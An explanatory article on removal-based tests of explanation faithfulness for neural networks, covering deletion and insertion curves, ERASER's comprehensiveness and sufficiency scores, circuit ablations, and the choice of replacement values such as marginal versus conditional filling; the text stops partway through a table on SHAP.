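# Removal-based tests of faithfulness, from deletion curves to circuit ablations

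## What a removal test measures

A removal test checks an explanation of a neural network's output. Suppose someone claims that a few words in a sentence, or a few components inside the network, account for an output. The tester removes those parts, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. In a second version, the tester removes everything else and measures how much of the output remains. Researchers first ran such tests on the pixels of images and the words of documents, and later on the internal components of language models. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some factor is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. They count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features.

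### Networks, attribution maps and circuits

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, called weights. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input.

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Given a film review, for instance, it might return a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative". A language model takes a text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. After "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris".

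Almost all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer as a stack of layers that all add their results to a shared running total, the residual stream, which holds one list of numbers for each token in the text. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. For example, a head might carry the identity of the landmark from "Colosseum" to the final "in", where the model produces its answer. An MLP layer transforms the numbers at each position separately, using units called neurons.

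Most explanations tested by removal are attribution maps or circuits. An attribution map scores every input feature by its importance to one prediction. In the review "A brilliant film", for example, "brilliant" might score 0.8 and "film" 0.05. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task. In the most studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

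### One formula, five open choices

Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on the input $x$, usually boiled down to a single number such as the probability of the predicted class. The tester chooses a set $S$ of parts, puts replacement values $r$ in their place, and computes

$$\Delta(S) = f(x) - f(x;\; S \leftarrow r).$$

A large $\Delta(S)$ counts as evidence that $S$ mattered to this output. The parts can be input words, with a blank token as $r$, or attention heads, with zeros as $r$. Circuit researchers call the internal version ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes it as overwriting an activation, running the model forward from there to the output, and comparing the result with the untouched model's output. One formula can cover both uses because, as Covert and colleagues point out, the principle applies to any node in a computation.

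The substitute value $r$ is easy to overlook. Most networks cannot run with part of the input missing, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value with another number. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, note that people often present importance scores without mentioning the substitute, although a feature can only be important relative to whatever replaces it.

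The tester has to settle five things before applying the formula. One is the unit to remove. On the input side, it can be a pixel, a patch of pixels, a word or a sentence. Inside the model, it can be a layer, a head, a neuron or a single connection. The unit matters because overwriting a head's output changes what every later component receives, whereas overwriting one connection changes what a single component receives. Another is which set of units to remove, and in what order. The tester can remove them one at a time, remove the ten highest-scoring ones together, or work down a ranking. Nobody can try every combination, since the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ different sets.

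The tester must also choose a replacement value, which can be grey, zero, a mask token, an average, or a value recorded on some other input. Another choice is whether to retrain the model. Keeping the trained model as it is tests it under unfamiliar conditions, while training a new model on the reduced data avoids this problem but tests a different model. Finally, the tester must choose a score, such as the drop in a probability, in a difference between two logits, or in accuracy over a whole dataset. These choices vary considerably in practice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tabulated the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect.

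### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing $S$ tests whether $S$ is necessary for a behaviour, while removing everything except $S$ tests whether $S$ is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active.

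For text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the distinction into two scores. ERASER is a collection of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let $e$ be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(e \text{ alone}).$$

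Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.30 without the chosen words, and 0.90 on the chosen words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.05. Unlike comprehensiveness, sufficiency is better when it is low.

The two scores can rank explanations differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking words, including by the model's attention weights and by its gradients (how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation). On five of the seven datasets, gradients scored better on comprehensiveness and attention scored better on sufficiency. The gap in sufficiency was below 0.02 on each of the five, so the difference in ranking is slight.

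Two toy classifiers show how much the answers can differ. The first calls a review positive if it contains at least one word of praise, and it is given a review whose only such words are "superb" and "brilliant". The second has learned the phrase "not bad" and needs both words to call a review positive.

| Words left in the review | "superb", "brilliant" | "not", "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | positive | positive |
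| First word only | positive | not positive |
| Second word only | positive | not positive |
| Neither | not positive | not positive |

In the review with "superb" and "brilliant", either word is sufficient for the verdict, so neither is necessary. Removing one word at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, even though the verdict depends entirely on the pair. In "not bad", by contrast, each word is necessary but not sufficient.

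Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point about components inside a network, using logic gates. Suppose component C fires if either A or B fires. Corrupting A alone has no effect on the output because B still works, and the same holds for B. But restoring A alone in a fully corrupted run brings back the correct output. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the output, and restoring only one does not fix it. They conclude that neither kind of evidence implies the other, and that an experimenter who only corrupts or only restores components will miss some of them.

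Trained networks show both patterns. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted small sets of neurons for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. At 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits alone gave the target word at least 95% of its usual probability. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16. In one of the prompts, removing 11 neurons at random left it at 99.8%. For some prompts, such as those with the target words "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but much of the probability remained after the circuit was removed, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

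*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living from lifeless things, reports the opposite pattern. The circuits that sufficed for the task were often large and spread out, but corrupting just the 20 highest-ranked connections pushed the faithfulness score below 0.1 in all four models the researchers tested. The necessary connections were therefore a small part of a much larger sufficient set.

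It makes sense, then, to run both tests, as recent circuit studies do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured the circuit's accuracy with everything else ablated, and the accuracy of everything else with the circuit ablated, which should be close to zero. It compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all of its random sets. This comparison matters because removing almost any large piece of a network does some damage, so a score is hard to interpret on its own.

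Even two good scores don't show that a set of components is the only one that could produce the effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes papers that call a set $S$ *the* mechanism because replacing its activations changes the output. This result shows that intervening on $S$ is enough to shift the output on average, but another set might do equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, concludes that "necessary" and "sufficient" hold only relative to the interventions and inputs actually tested.

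### Faithfulness and the missing answer key

People use removal tests to get evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of the model's reasoning and may be worse off than with no explanation.

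Usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. In the ERASER results, agreement with people and effect on the model also diverge, though less sharply. One of the methods tested, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. On film reviews, attention weights matched the passages that people had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of agreement), but removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more (by 0.187 against 0.129).

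A trained network usually has no known correct explanation against which to test the faithfulness of a proposed one. Human judges cannot supply it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model. Human-marked passages do not help either, since they record why a person would give the answer, and an explanation should work just as well for the model's mistakes. The exceptions are artificial models, such as the tiny transformers used by Miller and colleagues. Their weights are compiled from a known program, so one can tell which parts of the model produce its output.

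Removal tests fill this gap with an indirect measurement that relies on an assumption. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, who do not endorse it, checking an attribution map by erasing words assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. "Superb" and "brilliant" violate the assumption of independence.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always find one. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Circuit researchers have adopted the idea of degrees but use the word more narrowly. Miller and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as the degree to which it replicates the full model's performance. This measures sufficiency,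 so a circuit can score well even if the intact model mostly relies on something else. That is one reason *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also checked that ablating the parts it claimed to be relevant destroyed performance.

### Off-distribution inputs

An input is off-distribution if it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. A photograph with a grey square in the middle is a typical case. Activations can also be off-distribution. For example, an attention head whose output is exactly zero may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Because a removal test works by substitution, it tends to create such cases, and the model's output on them may be erratic for reasons that have little to do with the part being tested.

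Researchers disagree about how to state the problem. The usual version, which Hase and colleagues credit to Hooker and colleagues, is that the tester cannot tell whether a drop in performance comes from the lost information or from the strangeness of the altered input. Hase and colleagues find this too weak. They argue that for any particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. They object that the size of the drop depends partly on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training started, and that people do not expect an explanation to reflect these accidents.

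Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask token and measures how much the model's output drops. The output on the mask is the same whichever word it replaces, and nothing in the training data determined it, because the mask never occurred there. Suppose the model gives "brilliant" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If its output on the mask is 0.10, the word gets an importance of 0.85. If training from a different random start had made the output on the mask 0.90, the same word, with the same correct prediction, would get 0.05.

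## Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers usually test an attribution map by removing features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and recording the model's output after each removal. A deletion curve plots these outputs against the share of features removed. If the top-ranked features matter to the model, the curve should fall steeply at the start. Averaging over many removals and inputs reduces some of the chance effects that can distort the score of a single masked word, but almost every point on the curve still comes from an altered input.

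### Region perturbation

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues set out the procedure for colour photographs. They wanted an objective measure because people could otherwise judge a map only by eye.

The tester first lays a grid of small squares over the image and ranks the squares by their scores in the map. The tester then fills the top-ranked square with random colours, runs the classifier, and notes its score for the class it originally predicted. The second square follows while the first stays filled, then the third, and so on for $L$ steps. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ replacements, so that $x^{(0)}$ is the original. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop:

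$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. Removed squares stay removed, so a square whose removal causes a large drop at the first step usually adds to every later term too. A ranking that puts the most damaging squares first therefore tends to get a high AOPC.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which consists mainly of photographs of objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. Each square measured 9 by 9 pixels and covered 0.157% of the image. They filled each square with values drawn from a uniform distribution and stopped after 100 squares, when 15.7% of the image was gone. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. As a control, they also removed squares in random order.

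They compared three ways of producing a map. Sensitivity maps score each pixel by the size of its gradient. Deconvolution runs an approximate inverse of the network's operations to project the output back onto the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons in the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the original score.

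LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Sensitivity maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than random order. The lead over random order was much larger for object photographs than for scenes. Samek and colleagues think this is because a busy scene contains evidence for its class almost everywhere, so even random removal destroys some of it. Several of them had developed LRP. They argue that the test does not favour LRP, because it does not rely on LRP's rule that the shares must add up, and they kept LRP's earlier settings instead of tuning them.

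Samek and colleagues discuss off-distribution images when explaining why sensitivity maps did poorly on SUN397. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, so its gradients on SUN397 photographs describe its behaviour on inputs it was not properly trained for. They do not discuss the off-distribution images that their own test creates, although a photograph with 100 squares of coloured noise is probably at least as far from the training data. They say they used noise because a region should count as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and because they did not want the result to depend on a specialised way of removing information.

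### Deletion and insertion in RISE

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) continued the curve until the whole image was removed, and added a second curve for restoring it. Their deletion metric sets pixels to a constant value, most important first, and takes the area under the curve of the class probability, where a smaller area is better. Their insertion metric starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. They used a blurred copy because sharp-edged patches on a plain canvas can themselves look like objects.

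They offered these metrics as an alternative to checking whether a map's highest scores fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object. A map would score lower on that check for correctly showing that a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it.

RISE is also the name of the paper's method for producing maps. It covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the class probability each time, and averages the masks with these probabilities as weights. A pixel therefore gets a high score if the probability tends to be high when the pixel is visible. The paper compares RISE with LIME, with a sliding window that hides one patch at a time, and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer and so produces a coarse, smooth map. The results on ImageNet photographs with a network called ResNet50 were as follows.

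| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The order was the same on a second network, VGG16. RISE's good result is unsurprising, since both the method and the metrics hide pixels and measure the probability. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) report a general criticism of this kind: a removal metric is itself a kind of attribution method, so a good score may only show that two methods resemble each other. The comparison also lists no random ranking, so it is hard to tell how far above chance the four methods are.

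### Two rankings of four squares

Suppose an image consists of four squares, and two maps rank them differently. The classifier's score after each removal is:

| Squares removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ranking B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both rows start and end at the same score because the images there are identical. The AOPC averages the drops from 0.9:

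$$\text{AOPC}_A = \frac{0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8}{5} = 0.50, \qquad \text{AOPC}_B = \frac{0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8}{5} = 0.32.$$

For the deletion area, the tester joins the points with straight lines and adds up the strips beneath them. Each strip is a quarter of the axis wide, and the two end points count half:

$$\text{Area}_A = 0.25\,(0.45 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.375, \qquad \text{Area}_B = 0.25\,(0.45 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.05) = 0.60.$$

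Ranking A is better on both measures, as expected, because the AOPC is the starting score minus the average height of the curve. In practice the measures can differ because researchers stop at different points. Samek and colleagues removed less than a sixth of the image, whereas most of a RISE deletion curve comes from images that have lost more. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, stopped at 15% because images become less representative as more pixels disappear. Edin and colleagues also use a different formula, dividing by the number of removals (four here), which would give 0.625 and 0.40 for the same two curves.

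The tester can also remove the least important squares first. With a good map, the curve then stays high for as long as possible, so a low AOPC is good. This is insertion in reverse. If a map ranks the squares 1, 2, 3, 4, inserting them on a blank image shows the classifier square 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3. Deleting the least important square first leaves 1, 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then only 1. Gevaert and colleagues point out that the two procedures give the same score if the tester continues through every square and uses the same replacement value. Deleting the top squares first tests whether they are necessary, while inserting them first tests whether they are sufficient.

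Researchers also disagree about what to plot. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue for plotting the score of the class being explained rather than accuracy. A pixel can support two classes equally, so removing it lowers both scores without changing the model's prediction. Gevaert and colleagues worry about the reverse case, where the predicted class's score hardly changes but another class overtakes it, so they also count how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes.

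### Curves for text

ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to words. If an explanation picks out a fixed set of words, each score is a single difference between two model outputs. If a map scores every word, the tester must choose how many words count as the explanation, and averaging the difference over several cut-offs gives an AOPC. In Edin and colleagues' version, comprehensiveness is the AOPC with the highest-scoring words removed first, and sufficiency is the AOPC with the lowest-scoring words removed first. Low sufficiency is still good, because it means that removing the low-scoring words lowers the model's output only slightly.

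Edin and colleagues show that both scores depend on the model as well as on the map. They consider four small models that each return 1.0 when given four features with the value 1. For each model, they try every order of removing the features to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any map could reach.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
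| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the two linear models, the weights are the correct importances, so they give a perfect map for each model. In the model with more even weights, removing features in the correct order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. In the model that relies mostly on $x_3$, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both maps are perfectly faithful, but the second scores much better. The model with "or" behaves like the review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant". Removing only one of the pair doesn't change the output, so even the best ranking includes a removal that has no effect. The model with "and" behaves like "not bad", where the first removal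 causes the entire drop.

Trained networks differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for one and poor for the other. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by its limits:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

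Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, a search that keeps a few of the best partial orders at each step can estimate the limits. With BERT, a small language model from 2018, this search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve models and eight attribution methods. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the methods within a model. On a set of news articles, for instance, the rank correlation between raw and rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods, where 1 means an identical order. A raw AOPC can therefore be used to choose between maps of one model, but not to show that one model is easier to explain than another. They count eleven studies at leading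 machine learning venues that made comparisons across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues.

The same problem affects an early finding by Samek and colleagues. They saw the AOPC rise along with a network's accuracy during training, and took this as a sign that better-trained networks yield more meaningful maps. The AOPC may instead have risen because its highest possible value did.

### Controlling how much text remains

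Decoder-only language models, which include Llama and most current chat models, write one token at a time based on the preceding text. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test for these models in 2024. The tester keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and sets the numerical representations of the other words to zero, rather than deleting the top-ranked words outright. The tester then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

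Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when important words tend to stay, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when they tend to go, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when the whole input is zero. The two scores are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Unlike in ERASER, high values are good for both.

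In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this test. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words, which helps the model reproduce its answer. For a four-word text, a map with the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 keeps two words on average. A second map with the scores 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 ranks the words identically but keeps only 1.2 on average, so the two maps can get different results.

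The effect was large. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods kept between 18 and 21. Random scores reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with less than 0.09 for each of the three. They beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words. The bias is much harder to see in soft comprehensiveness, where random scores got 0.005 and most methods scored between 0.004 and 0.006.

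Their remedy is to fix the expected share of words kept, $\pi$, before comparing methods. They raise all scores of a map to a common power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. With $\pi = 0.3$, the first map in the example gets $\alpha = 2$. Its scores then become exactly those of the second map, and the two tie, as they should. Huang and Chan vary $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws at each value, and take the area under the resulting curve.

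With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first among nine methods on one model and second on the other. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness over five datasets on both models, but on one model its lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which some scores exceeded 2. On the other four datasets, attention weights averaged 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55.

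Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods rank the wrong words highest. They also acknowledge that inputs with zeroed words may still look unlike natural text.

### Reliability of the scores

Researchers cannot directly check whether a deletion metric measures faithfulness without knowing the correct attributions, but they can check whether its results are consistent. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their checks from psychological testing, where researchers test whether different examiners reach the same verdict. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the attribution methods. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and removed up to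 100 single pixels per image. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which highlights outlines and does not use the network.

They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the metrics was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector. One method can therefore score clearly better than another on average over 10,000 images and still score worse on many of them. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether the map for a particular decision is right.

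The order of removal mattered even more. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient-based methods that allow negative scores did best. When the least important were removed first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they replaced pixels with the average colour of the dataset, which changes little in a large patch of plain sky, and methods resembling edge detection give such patches low scores. Second, negative scores mark pixels that count against the predicted class. Removing these should raise the classifier's output, but for 59% of the images the probability was already above 0.99, so it could hardly rise. On just the 1,600 images with a probability of at most 0.8, the methods with negative scores did better than random removal, as they should.

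Both reasons concern the replacement value or the classifier and have little to do with the quality of the maps. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested a single network and that their results only illustrate what can go wrong.

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the exercise with 14 methods on eight image datasets and confirmed that different metrics often correlate weakly. *Sanity Checks* had reported that switching the replacement from average colour to random colours changed which method ranked first. Gevaert and colleagues are less worried about this. On ImageNet, deletion scores with constant, blurred and random replacements correlated at between 0.69 and 0.87. Correlations of this size still allow closely matched methods to swap places, so the two findings are compatible.

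They also found that results do not carry over from one dataset to another. DeepSHAP, a slower refinement of DeepLIFT, beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but lost to it on more than half of the images of handwritten digits. They recommend that developers run their own comparison on their own data, with a random control and a statistical test. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopted two of the reliability checks from *Sanity Checks*. However, *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, still describes a high AOPC as the sign of a useful map.

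When Wang and Wang removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, random removal, the control, at first lowered the score faster than removal in the order given by Grad-CAM. By this test, random maps would explain the network better than Grad-CAM does. Wang and Wang attribute the result to the pattern of missing pixels. Grad-CAM's smooth maps remove one connected patch, while random removal scatters isolated dots across the image, which may disturb the network more. Three methods whose top pixels are also scattered did better than the others they tested. One of them was the plain gradient, which had come last when Samek and colleagues removed whole squares. The two studies used different networks, so the size of the removed unit may not be the only reason for the difference.

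To separate the effect of which pixels are removed from the effect of their spatial pattern, Wang and Wang removed pixels at random from the 15,000 to 30,000 that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's order or fully random removal. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was largest when about half of the chosen pixels were gone, and it disappeared as the rest were removed. The pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest therefore did matter, but its deletion curve also depended on how the removed pixels were spread.

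## What replaces a removed pixel or word

The off-distribution objection is that a removal test cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect of giving the model an input unlike those it was trained on. An unfamiliar grey square can make an unimportant region look important, and a replacement that resembles the predicted class can hide the effect of removing an important one.

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into the problem when they let a program search for the regions to delete. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region whose deletion ruins the score of a class $c$. They describe a deletion by a mask $m$ with a value for every pixel, from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and search for the mask that minimises

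$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(x; m).$$

The search for a mask minimizes the sum of the deleted area, weighted by $\lambda$, and the class score after the deletion. It should delete the object in the photograph, but it often produced fine patterns that disrupted the network's classification. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. In another photograph, it added sharp, artificial shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole.

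Fong and Vedaldi grant that such weaknesses are a real property of the network, but they wanted to explain its behaviour in normal use, where images like these practically never occur. Constant colours and noise caused more trouble than blurring because they create sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi shifted the mask slightly at random during the search and penalised jagged masks so that the result could not depend on tiny details.

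Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, argue more generally that every way of removing evidence introduces new evidence. If the tester paints a region plain green, the classifier may treat it as grass and raise the score of animals often photographed on grass, such as giraffes. This can happen even if the green patch resembles the classifier's training data. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to draw masks, and they randomly varied the replacement to keep the network from exploiting the side effects of any one kind. Half the time the replacement was a blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it was a random colour with noise.

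To score finished maps, they avoided replacement values altogether. The tester cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the highlighted region, resizes it to fill the classifier's input, and computes

$$s = \log(\max(a, 0.05)) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class. Lower is better. A rectangle covering 20% of the image with a probability of 0.8 gets −1.39, while the whole image with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.11. Cropping has its own side effects, because resizing ignores the rectangle's proportions and may stretch the object. It also tests only whether the region is sufficient.

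The swirls on the cup came from a search for the network's weak points, so they probably overstate the danger for a deletion curve, where the ranking is fixed in advance. But ordinary curves can have the same problem. In Wang and Wang's experiment, scattered random dots at first lowered the score faster than the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest.

### Ways to fill the gap

Covert and colleagues sort 26 explanation methods partly by what each does with a removed feature. Write $x_K$ for the values the tester keeps and $R$ for the features the tester removes. Each method has to define what the model would return if it had only $x_K$. They call this a subset function and require that its result depend only on the kept values. Most methods also make it match the model's ordinary output when the tester keeps everything. The list below gives the main options and adds noise, which comes from the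 image studies.

| Replacement | Output after removal | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed default, such as black or grey | $f(x_K, r_R)$ | The default is neutral for this model |
| Blur or noise | $f$ on the image with $R$ blurred or randomised | The blur leaves no useful information, or the noise adds none |
| Marginal filling | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_K, X_R)]$ | The model behaves sensibly on combinations that never occur |
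| Conditional filling | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_K = x_K]$ | The tester can work out which values go with the kept ones |
| Gaps during training | $f(x_K, 0)$, with zeros standing for gaps in training too | Practice with gaps does not change what the tester wants to explain |

Suppose the tester removes a square of sky from a photograph of a boat. Marginal filling draws the replacement from the whole dataset, so it may paste in the square at the same position in a photograph of a dog. Conditional filling draws only replacements that fit the rest of the picture, so it usually paints more sky. In "The film was ___ from start to finish", marginal filling might insert "Tuesday", while conditional filling would insert "gripping" or "dull". With either method, the tester repeats the draw many times and averages the model's outputs, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for this averaging.

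Some popular replacements preserve information they are meant to remove. A blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain, so the model's output still depends on the deleted pixels. On tabular data, LIME replaces a category with a different one chosen at random. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so the replacement reveals the original.

Marginal methods differ in how they draw the removed values. KernelSHAP, a widely used program, draws them together, so they fit one another but may clash with the kept values. QII draws each one separately, so the removed values may also clash with one another. IME, an early method, samples evenly from each feature's whole range, however rare the values are. Conditional filling usually requires a second model, such as a generative model that paints the missing region, as in FIDO-CA, or a surrogate that learns to predict the original model's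 average output from partial inputs. In the last approach on the list, the tester trains a separate model for every set of kept features.

Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional filling is consistent with the axioms of probability. Suppose $f(x)$ is the correct probability that a review is positive given all its words. If the tester averages $f(x)$ over the words likely to fill the gap, the result is the correct probability given only the remaining words. None of the other replacements guarantees this. Covert and colleagues treat removing a feature as not knowing its value. Someone who wants to know which inputs a particular model uses may define removal differently.

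### The dispute over marginal and conditional filling

The two ideas came into conflict over SHAP, an attribution method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. The tester adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's score is the average change it causes over all orders. Until a feature is added, a replacement value has to stand in for it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but in practice approximated it with marginal filling, which is easier to compute.

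Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. Their simplest example has two features that are always identical. Both are 1 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For a case where both are 1, the averages are:

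| Features kept | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
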